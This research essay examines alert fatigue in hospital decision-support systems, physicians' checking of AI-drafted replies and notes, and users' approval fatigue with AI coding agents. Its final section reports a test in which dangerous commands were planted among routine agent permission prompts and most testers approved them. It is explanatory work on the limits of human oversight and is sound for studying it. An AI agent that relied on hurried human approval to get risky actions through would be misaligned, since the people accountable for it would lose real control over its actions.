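Acceptance rates do not show whether anyone read the alert. The time an alert stays open is a better indication. In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) measured this for 1.2 million pop-ups that 3,796 clinicians saw at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient pop-ups and 39% of the outpatient ones in under three seconds, and about a quarter of the inpatient ones in under two.

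Two seconds is too short to read a paragraph about a patient's kidneys, but it may be enough to recognise a familiar alert and remember what to do. Elias and colleagues accept that some quick closures could be informed decisions, but they think many of those under two seconds were probably habit.

Elias and colleagues also measured how long clinicians viewed a new alert as they got used to it. The alert appeared when a clinic patient had uncontrolled blood pressure, and the clinician had to choose or type a reason or a planned response. The median viewing time was 10 seconds in each of the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there. Practice could account for the whole fall, since people fill in a short form faster once they know it. If clinicians had gradually cared less about the alert, the time would probably have kept falling, at least until it reached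 the minimum needed to click through the form. The researchers could not check whether the six-second responses were worse for patients.

Clinicians spent a median of 49 seconds a month on inpatient pop-ups and 28 seconds on outpatient ones. Elias and colleagues conclude that the time alerts take is unlikely to cause alert fatigue, and that the interruption and the triviality of most alerts are more likely causes.

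That conclusion is reasonable for the median clinician, who saw 12 pop-ups a month, but it is partly circular, since the total time is small because people close the pop-ups so quickly. Even at 20 seconds each, reading all 12 would take only four minutes. But the busiest 5% of clinicians saw 41% of all the pop-ups, an average of 169 a month each. Reading those at the same rate would take about 56 minutes, and these clinicians spent about 13. Overload is therefore plausible only for a minority of clinicians, but they receive a large share of the alerts. The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the researchers could not time them accurately.

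On the wards, 62% of the Duke pop-ups asked for missing data or concerned billing and documentation, and only 4.4% concerned patient safety. Clinicians still kept safety alerts open longer, for a median of 5.2 seconds compared with 2.6 seconds for the rest. Some of that difference may be typing time, because safety alerts more often required a written reason or a changed order. On the wards, alerts that required a typed or selected response took about 7 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the simplest alerts.

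### One depression alert among hundreds of others

The closest field test of spillover comes from UCLA Health, a large academic health system in Los Angeles. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) tracked one alert for three and a half years while the number of other alerts changed. Before many appointments, patients filled in a standard depression questionnaire. If the score suggested at least mild depression, the alert appeared in the physician's navigation window without blocking any work. The physician could use it to add a diagnosis, open clinical guidance, or record that the patient was already in treatment, had a referral or had declined help. The alert appeared in 55,649 visits with 418 physicians.

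For each visit, Murad and colleagues counted the non-medication alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. They then divided the visits into four groups of about equal size and adjusted for physician and patient characteristics.

| Alerts the physician had seen in the past 90 days | Adjusted share of depression alerts with a response | Odds ratio against the lowest group |
|---|---|---|
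| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% | 1 |
| 125 to 333 | 42.0% | 1.12 |
| 334 to 720 | 31.5% | 0.71 |
| More than 720 | 19.8% | 0.38 |

The share of alerts with a response fell by about half, not by the 62% that an odds ratio of 0.38 might suggest, because odds are the chance of a response divided by the chance of no response. This is still a large difference for an alert that had not changed. The median physician saw the depression alert 72 times in the whole study, whereas those in the top group had seen more than 720 alerts in 90 days. Almost all of these must have been about something else, which makes the study a test of spillover.

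Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded to 35.2% of depression alerts that appeared alone and 29.7% of those that appeared with three or more others. The difference was clear only among physicians in the middle two groups by number of recent alerts. Those with the fewest recent alerts seemed to cope with a few at once, and those with the most responded so rarely that a few more made no difference.

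This pattern fits neither of the mechanisms that Ancker and colleagues tested. If overload were the main cause, the alerts competing for attention in the same visit should have mattered most. If physicians became desensitized only to alerts they had seen many times, hundreds of alerts about other subjects should have had little effect. Murad and colleagues describe a learning effect from recent experience. Physicians may have learned that the alerts in that window were seldom worth a click and applied the lesson to all of them, in which case an afternoon with few alerts would not change their response.

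The timing supports this explanation. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts in these visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Physicians had been responding to 50 to 60% of the depression alerts each month for well over a year. After June, the rate declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major upgrade of the record system in November 2019 and before the pandemic closed clinics in March 2020, so neither can have started it. An administrator who checked the response rate to the depression alert a month after the new alerts arrived would probably have concluded that they had done no harm.

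The slight rise in the second group, of under three percentage points, is harder to interpret. Murad and colleagues suggest that a moderate number of alerts makes physicians more responsive. Because the depression alert did not interrupt anyone, a physician who rarely got alerts might not have been in the habit of looking where it appeared. They also use the rise to argue against a rival explanation, that physicians who see many alerts know the condition better and need less guidance, because that should have produced a steady decline. But a rise this small could easily reflect something else about the first group, for example that it included physicians who had just joined or who worked in the clinic one day a week.

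Confounding is a larger worry, since nobody assigned physicians to see more alerts. Murad and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each physician, which in effect compares the same physician at times of high and low exposure, and got essentially the same result. That rules out the explanation that careless physicians happen to get more alerts, but not changes that affected everyone over the same period. Exposure rose and responses fell in the same years, and the model's listed adjustments don't include calendar time. If physicians lost interest in the depression alert for an unrelated reason in late 2019, the decline could look like an effect of the other alerts. The model also doesn't adjust for how many patients a physician had recently seen, so a high count of alerts may partly indicate a heavy workload. In an earlier study that Murad and colleagues cite, some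 of Ancker's group found no evidence of fatigue with a different depression-related alert.

A click is also a poor measure of care. Murad and colleagues counted any use of the alert's buttons or links as a response, so a physician who talked to a patient about depression but ignored the alert counted as unresponsive. Psychiatrists in the study responded to about 8% of the alerts, compared with 35% for general internists. They were very unlikely to be neglecting depression, and presumably recorded it elsewhere or were already treating it. Some of the decline among other physicians may likewise have been in their use of the buttons and not in their attention to patients. Physicians did respond more often when the questionnaire score was higher, with the odds rising about 5% per point, or roughly 60% for a ten-point difference, so at least some of them were evidently reading the alerts.

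I would expect a randomised trial to find some spillover here, though perhaps a smaller effect than this one.

 Even so, this remains the best evidence that alerts on other subjects reduce the response to a useful one.

### Messages that take attention from something else

Extra alerts could reduce the response to a good one by using up attention or by lowering trust in alerts generally. The clearest randomised evidence on attention comes from outside medicine. Trachtman (2019), in *Intervention Externalities due to Limited Attention*, recruited 3,845 people through Facebook advertisements for a study of two habits, daily meditation and logging meals, which participants tracked on phone apps. For four weeks, some got text messages about meditation, some got messages about meals, some got both, some were paid to log meals, and a control group got nothing.

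Messages about meditation nearly doubled the rate of meditation but reduced meal logging by 19%. Messages about meals more than doubled meal logging but reduced meditation by 29%. The published version, *Does Promoting One Healthy Behavior Detract from Others?* (2024), reports the same range of reductions, 19 to 29%. Someone who evaluated either set of messages only by the habit it promoted would have missed the reduction in the other.

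Trachtman considered three explanations. Under overload, messages about one habit interfere with messages about the other. Under depletion, doing one task leaves people with less energy for the other. Under diversion, a message makes people think about one habit instead of the other, whether or not they act on it. If depletion were the cause, the treatment that most increased its own habit should also have reduced the other habit the most. Payments raised meal logging by 38 percentage points and messages raised it by 17, yet they reduced meditation by almost the same amount (2.5 and 2.8 points). If overload were the cause, two sets of messages together should have done worse than their separate effects imply, but Trachtman found no such interaction. Diversion is therefore the most likely of the three explanations.

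If alerts also divert clinicians' attention, a useless alert may divert about as much as a useful one, because the diversion comes from bringing the alert's subject to mind. A reviewer who asks only whether a new feature does any good would overlook this effect. Trachtman also mentions a study by Medina (2017) in which reminders to pay credit-card bills reduced late fees but increased overdraft fees. Both payments came out of the same bank account, so money may explain the result as well as attention does.

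Prescribing differs greatly from using a meditation app. The participants were volunteers with no duty to do either activity, and most skipped both on most days. A drug alert reaches a physician at the moment of the decision it concerns, so the physician has less opportunity to forget it. The evidence on whether participants read their messages is closer to the hospital's problem. A raffle that Trachtman sent by text message gave a rough check on this, and those who got both sets of messages seemed less likely to read them than those who got one. Similarly, in a randomised trial of public health messages cited by Ancker and colleagues, Baseman and colleagues found that the odds of recipients remembering a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

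### Whether distrust spreads from one tool to another

Psychologists have studied trust in groups of automated aids since the 1990s. They distinguish component-specific trust, in which a user judges each aid on its own record, from system-wide trust, in which the user judges the group as a unit. With system-wide trust, one bad aid lowers the user's trust in the good ones. Researchers call this the pull-down effect.

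In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. Participants blended their experience of both aids into a single estimate of the system's reliability instead of judging each aid separately.

The same research group also tested more than two gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Giving participants information and feedback about the aids improved their performance, but judging by how often they agreed with each aid, they still largely trusted the aids as a group rather than individually. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide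 Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges and made only one aid unreliable, which reduced participants' trust in the seven perfect ones.

Tunstall and colleagues also compared two kinds of error by the faulty aid, false alarms and missed failures, and found that false alarms did more to spread distrust. This matters for hospitals because clinical alerts err mostly by firing too often. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients on the wards, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting. In some cases, unsustainable fatigue among nurses had led to alarms being deliberately disabled or avoided. But those studies concern how a device's false alarms affect responses to that same device, which is step 1, not step 2.

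Other experiments found that people can judge each part of an automated system separately. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) describe studies by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems. When one subsystem became faulty, participants lost trust in it but not in the others. They had several sessions over several days to learn how the plant behaved. Most people in the later experiments were students with less than an hour's practice, and many worked under time pressure or had a second task. Lopez and colleagues suggest that such conditions push people to trust or distrust the system as a whole.

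Making the aids look different has not reliably stopped distrust of one from spreading to the others. In one experiment that Lopez and colleagues cite, it spread among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Lopez and colleagues tested different voices instead, asking 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through an assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had an assistant with a different name and voice for each room. Everything worked at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time.

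Average trust in the living room fell in both groups, from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale with four voices and from 47 to 21 with one voice. Trust in the other rooms barely moved with four voices but rose from about 46 to about 65 with one. Lopez and colleagues interpret this rise as a form of system-wide trust, since a fault in one room changed opinions of the rest. But it is the opposite of the pull-down effect, because the working rooms apparently looked better next to one that kept failing. The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on how often participants used the assistants. Across both groups, use fell in the living room and rose in the other rooms, though the averages show that rise only among people with one voice.

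Experienced professionals may be better at telling aids apart. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Lyons and colleagues had 13 fighter pilots monitor four drones at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, but it did increase their mental workload. With 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needed replication.

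Clinicians resemble the pilots in their experience and the students in their divided attention, so it is hard to say which result applies to them. The interviews by Newton and colleagues suggest that both do to some extent. The junior doctors mostly described fatigue with specific types of alert, but some had become "suspicious of alerts in general" after seeing many irrelevant ones. The doctors seldom blamed the number of alerts alone, and complained more about repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving at once. They also felt overloaded by pagers, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages, which a count of alerts would not include.

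### A good tool next to a poor one

An invented example shows how much depends on telling tools apart. A hospital has a tool that produces 1,000 alerts, 20 of which matter. It then adds a second tool that also produces 1,000 alerts, only 2 of which matter. In general, if two tools produce *n*₁ and *n*₂ alerts, and shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of those alerts matter, the pooled share is

(*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

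Here that is 22 out of 2,000, or 1.1%. The last column of the table assumes that reading an alert takes 20 seconds.

| Alerts | Number | Number that matter | Share that matter | Reading time per alert that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 17 minutes |
| Poorer tool | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 167 minutes |
| Both together | 2,000 | 22 | 1.1% | 30 minutes |

Suppose a physician thinks that finding an alert that matters is worth up to 20 minutes of reading. Before the second tool arrives, reading the alerts is worthwhile. If the physician cannot tell the two tools' alerts apart, finding one that matters now takes 30 minutes, and the sensible response is to stop reading any of them. The physician then misses the twenty useful alerts the hospital already had, as well as the two that the second tool added.

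If the physician can tell the two tools' alerts apart, the pooled share does not matter. The physician keeps reading the better tool's alerts at 17 minutes each and dismisses the other tool's alerts unread. Closing 1,000 pop-ups at two seconds each still wastes 33 minutes, but the better tool's alerts remain just as worth reading.

Most people are probably somewhere in between. Let *w* stand for how far the physician's opinion of the better tool depends on the pooled record, with 0 for fully component-specific trust and 1 for fully system-wide trust. The physician then treats the better tool as if the share of its alerts that matter were

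(1 − *w*) × 2% + *w* × 1.1%.

At 20 minutes of reading per find, the alerts are worth reading only if at least one in 60, or 1.67%, matters. The physician's estimate drops below that once *w* exceeds about 0.37. A partial mix-up can therefore be enough to make the alerts seem not worth reading, and it has the most effect on a tool that was only just worth reading. In practice the change would be less abrupt, because physicians value their time differently and few know these percentages.

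Whether clinicians can tell two tools apart depends a good deal on what appears on the screen. One doctor told Newton and colleagues that allergy and interaction alerts often looked the same, so telling them apart took longer. The blood-pressure alert at Duke had its own form to fill in, which would have made it hard to confuse with a billing prompt.

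## AI drafts that are accepted without being checked

An AI draft that a clinician accepts without reading can harm the patient only when the software was wrong, whereas an unread alert can do so only when the software was right.

| What the physician does | If the software is right | If the software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses an alert unread | The patient loses a useful warning | No harm |
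| Sends a draft unread | The physician saves time | The patient gets the error |

Inattention is usually harmless with both alerts and drafts, since most alerts don't matter and most drafts are fine, but it raises the override rate for alerts and lowers it for drafts. A physician who had stopped reading the screen by six in the evening would dismiss every alert and send every draft as written. The hospital's logs would show a 100% override rate for alerts, which might cause concern, and a 100% acceptance rate for drafts, which a vendor could present as proof that clinicians like the product. A low override rate for drafts can therefore be a sign that clinicians aren't reading them. The same is true of requests to approve an AI agent's next action, where the easy click also accepts the software's choice.

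### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose a parent writes that a child is vomiting and unusually thirsty, and the software drafts a reply about stomach viruses. A complacent physician glances at the draft and sends it because the last fifty were fine. A physician with automation bias may read every word, but starts from the draft's answer, sees that it fits the vomiting, and never asks what else could explain the thirst. Making physicians spend longer on each draft might reduce complacency but do little about bias.

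*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people working with automated and decision-support systems. Parasuraman and Manzey see complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects experts, as well as teams, and they concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

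Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't flag a problem. For example, a physician who relies on drug alerts may overlook an interaction that the software misses.

If complacency depends on what else a person has to do, as the finding about competing tasks suggests, physicians could check a drafting tool well when it is the only new feature and badly when it is one of ten. A page of fluent text also takes longer to check than a reading on a dial, which probably makes complacency more tempting, but the review cannot show this because its studies predate generative AI.

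### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation with 20 primary-care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician got 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious faults in four of the drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

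PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts, and only one of the 20 physicians caught them all. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each fault, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

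Medical Economics also reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent the faulty drafts without edits. Since at least 13 missed each fault, at least four must have edited each draft and still left the fault in. They may have only shortened a sentence or added a greeting. A hospital that treated edited drafts as checked would have counted these as successes.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. They also knew their messages would not go to real patients, which could have made them less careful than usual. Twenty people and four faults are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. Still, nearly all of the physicians let at least one serious fault through, and the artificial setting is probably not the only reason.

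Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They could not test this because they did not vary the share of faulty drafts. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, presumably a far higher rate than a hospital would tolerate in a product it had bought. The study therefore does not show whether physicians would catch a larger or smaller share of faults if faults were much rarer.

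### The low-prevalence effect

Psychologists have studied a similar question in visual search tasks, such as looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Wolfe and others in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when the researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

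Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 12% when cancer was common among the images and 30% in the normal flow of clinical work, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Miss rates can be much higher for extremely rare targets. Players in a study by Mitroff spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

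Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study how people respond when targets are rare. They used two measures from signal detection theory: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, so people needed much more evidence before reporting a target. If reviewers of drafts behave the same way, some of them will notice an odd dose and let it pass. Others may miss it because they aren't paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

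A second reviewer may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on people who label rare cases for training AI, explains that reviewers who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias. They then make the same errors, so combining their answers does not cancel the errors out.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is as strong for AI drafts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right, which kept confirming that "nothing there" was the correct answer. In tests on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, people who got no feedback showed no reliable low-prevalence effect. Physicians seldom learn right away that a draft they sent was wrong, so they may be more like the people who got no feedback.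 But mammogram readers presumably don't get instant feedback in the clinic either, and they still missed more cancers there. Another reason for doubt is that smaller studies in the analysis tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the published average is too high.

Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through. If half of all drafts are faulty and reviewers miss 10% of the faulty ones, five faulty drafts in every hundred get through. If 2% are faulty and reviewers miss 40% of those, fewer than one in a hundred gets through. The low-prevalence effect therefore doesn't justify worse drafts. But it means that human review catches a smaller share of the remaining errors as the software improves, and that a test with many planted errors will probably overstate how well people catch rare ones.

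### How much checking a draft deserves

Checking less when errors are rarer can also be sensible, just as dismissing useless alerts can. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best amount of checking in a simple model. A share *q* of drafts contain an error. Finding an error that is there takes *κ* minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and an error that gets through costs *c* minutes of somebody's time later. If the reviewer checks for *V* minutes, the chance of missing an error that is present is e^(−*V*/*κ*). The expected cost per draft, leaving out the time spent requesting it and waiting for it, is then

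*V* + *q* (1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)) *R* + *q* e^(−*V*/*κ*) *c*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *V* to zero gives the chance of a miss at which the cost is lowest:

e^(−*V*/*κ*) = *q*₀ / *q*, where *q*₀ = *κ* / (*c* − *R*).

When the error rate is below the threshold *q*₀, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error wastes ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

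| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

The share of errors missed rises steeply as errors become rarer, much as in the low-prevalence effect, even though this reviewer checks exactly the right amount. As the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, better drafts save the reviewer time but don't reduce the number of errors that get through. The constant 8.5 depends on the model's assumption about how checking finds errors, and Lijo shows that it changes under other assumptions.

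The model also gives a precise meaning to "less than its error rate warrants" in the definition of complacency. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts contain an error, when the real figure is 10%, would check each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and miss 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but results in a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft once the time later lost to the errors is included.

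Experience may not correct the mistake. In 50 seconds, this reviewer finds only about 15% of the errors present, or 1.5 errors per hundred drafts, which looks like good confirmation of a belief that 1% are wrong. To be 95% confident that the real rate is below the threshold in Lijo's example, the reviewer would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors.

Other features could let more errors through even when the reviewer knows the true error rate. Suppose the alerts and drafts from the rest of the software make each of the reviewer's minutes twice as valuable, while the later consequences of an error stay the same. The threshold then rises from 0.85% to about 1.7%, and twice as many errors get through from any drafting tool with an error rate above 1.7%. This happens because the reviewer has less time for each draft, even though they still divide that time sensibly.

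Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that compared AI-drafted financial briefs with company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate a tenth of the real one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did with the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. These results are weak evidence of how a tired physician would behave, because the reviewer was an AI with explicit costs in its prompt.

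Lijo also discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), who gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than a control group without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Either overtrust or low stakes would explain this result. Even a consultant who knew the AI's error rate might not check much if a wrong answer had no consequences.

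### Reading the edits

Hospitals can at least measure how much clinicians edit AI drafts in live use. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe, which drafts a visit note from a recording of the conversation, for 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing data for only 960 of them because of technical problems. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in those notes and left 14.9% of the notes exactly as drafted. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

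Light editing might mean that the drafts were good or that the physicians checked them poorly. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they rated, so they could have left 14.9% unedited without any lapse in care. However, they reported a potentially serious error in 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%), such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the plan. The pilot did not show whether physicians corrected such errors in the final notes.

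The ratings are also limited because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. These physicians had volunteered for the pilot and knew that the health system was evaluating the notes, so they were probably more attentive than most later users will be. However, AI models have improved considerably since 2024, so current drafts may contain fewer errors.

The percentage of words changed in a draft is a poor measure of how important the changes are. Correcting one wrong dose in a 400-word note changes 0.25% of the words, while rewriting a few clumsy sentences can change 10%. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at UC Irvine Health about their edits. Seventeen described correcting factual, transcription or attribution errors, and 26 described making notes more professional or quicker to read.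 These figures count clinicians rather than edits, but they suggest that much of the editing is for style.

The interviews also contain good evidence that clinicians checked the drafts. They caught one draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient and another that included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy. Several restored the word "possibly" where the software had turned a suspicion into a diagnosis. Most of the interviewees had used the tool in more than 50 visits, so regular use had evidently not stopped them from reading the drafts.

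Omissions leave no wrong sentence for a reader to notice. They were the most common problem in the UC Davis ratings, at 18% of drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The UC Davis physicians may have found so many because they had just seen the patient and could compare the note with their memory of the visit. Someone reading an AI summary of another doctor's notes can't make that comparison. The paper also notes that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though the comparison is rough because there were so few faults.

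Handing the check to a second AI model does not solve this. Fox and colleagues tested eight ways of prompting a model to check notes against transcripts. The models scored a flawed note below its correct version in 79% to 94% of cases when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something had been omitted. Guessing would achieve 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of the two methods that did this still found only 37% of the notes with omissions.

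Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time to catch early signs that physicians have become less vigilant. The trend is ambiguous without an independent measure of errors. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes a month, 50 of which contain an error. Its physicians correct 40 of these and miss 10. A year later, they correct only 20 a month. The table shows two possible explanations.

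| | Errors in the drafts | Errors corrected | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| A year later, if the drafts improved | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| A year later, if checking got worse | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The editing log would look the same in both cases, although one leaves six times as many errors in the record as the other. To tell them apart, the clinic would have to compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits.

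Neither the two-month pilot nor the simulation can show what happens over a longer period. Each also examined only one AI feature, so neither shows whether a physician who gets drafted notes, drafted replies and chart summaries from the same system checks each of them less than a physician who gets only one.

### Clinicians who rewrite drafts or don't use them

Many clinicians don't readily accept AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. These findings make it unlikely that most clinicians were sending drafts without checking them, at least with the tools of that period.

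Editing takes time, so the savings from drafts are small. The scoping review found no consistent reduction in measured time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that researchers at New York University found drafts cut response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, though reviewing and editing may cancel out some of that gain.

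A larger analysis suggests that drafts can even add work, because editing a flawed one may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Researchers at Dartmouth examined 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care physicians, and built a tool that compares AI-generated replies with those clinicians write. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or used irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Physicians who work with Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told him that drafts save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, so the extra work probably comes mainly from long drafts.

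The Dartmouth team has not yet measured how long physicians spend editing drafts. The comparison shows how much a clinician would have to change a draft to turn it into the reply they would have written themselves. A busy clinician might settle for the draft instead. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid-reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI reply suggested that the medication might call for some changes to her diet, whereas her physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI reply contains no obvious mistake, so to improve it a reviewer has to think through the patient's case again, a step that reviewers tend to skip because of automation bias.

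Physicians also edit heavily in part because the drafts are poor, so the heavy editing may not last. The Dartmouth researchers reduced the editing needed by 26% when they adapted the AI to each physician's style. Burdick guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once physicians have to change less than 30% of the text. By then, physicians will have much less reason to rewrite replies, and the remaining mistakes will be in drafts that sound like their own writing.

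## Repeated approval of AI agents' actions

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily, so most of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from coding. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent works in small steps. Before a step that could do damage, it displays the command it is about to run and waits for the programmer to allow or deny it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval in its manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

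Someone who asks an AI tool to draft a reply has one draft to check, but someone who gives an agent a task may have to approve or reject a long series of actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, found that some users let the agent do anything without asking because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The prompts are also hard to judge because they show the command and not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and a programmer would have to read the script to find out what that is.

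Users with approval fatigue grant an agent's repeated requests for permission without examining them, much as complacent users send drafts without reading them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

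Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes the most direct test of approval fatigue. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

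Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic had built blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Even the early refusal rate of 17% is very low. If testers had maintained it throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. The decline within sessions therefore accounts for only about 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals, or 4%, and shorter sessions alone would have prevented few of these mistakes. Some testers may have already been in the habit of clicking "allow" from earlier work with agents, and others may not have recognised the danger.

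The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistaken approval would have had no consequences for them. They therefore had less reason to read closely than a developer whose own work is at risk. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for developers at work, although knowing about the evaluation may have made the testers more careful.

The decline from 17% to 5% could reflect a change in which testers remained. Anthropic does not describe assigning session lengths at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and refuse a quarter of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hasty and refuse 5%. Together they refuse 17% early on. If only the hasty testers get past 50 prompts, the refusal rate falls to 5% even though nobody has become less attentive. The decline fits the claim that people scrutinize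 each output less when there are more of them, and it resembles Murad and colleagues' finding that physicians responded less to a depression alert after seeing many other alerts. But it is weak evidence that the prompts themselves made testers less attentive.

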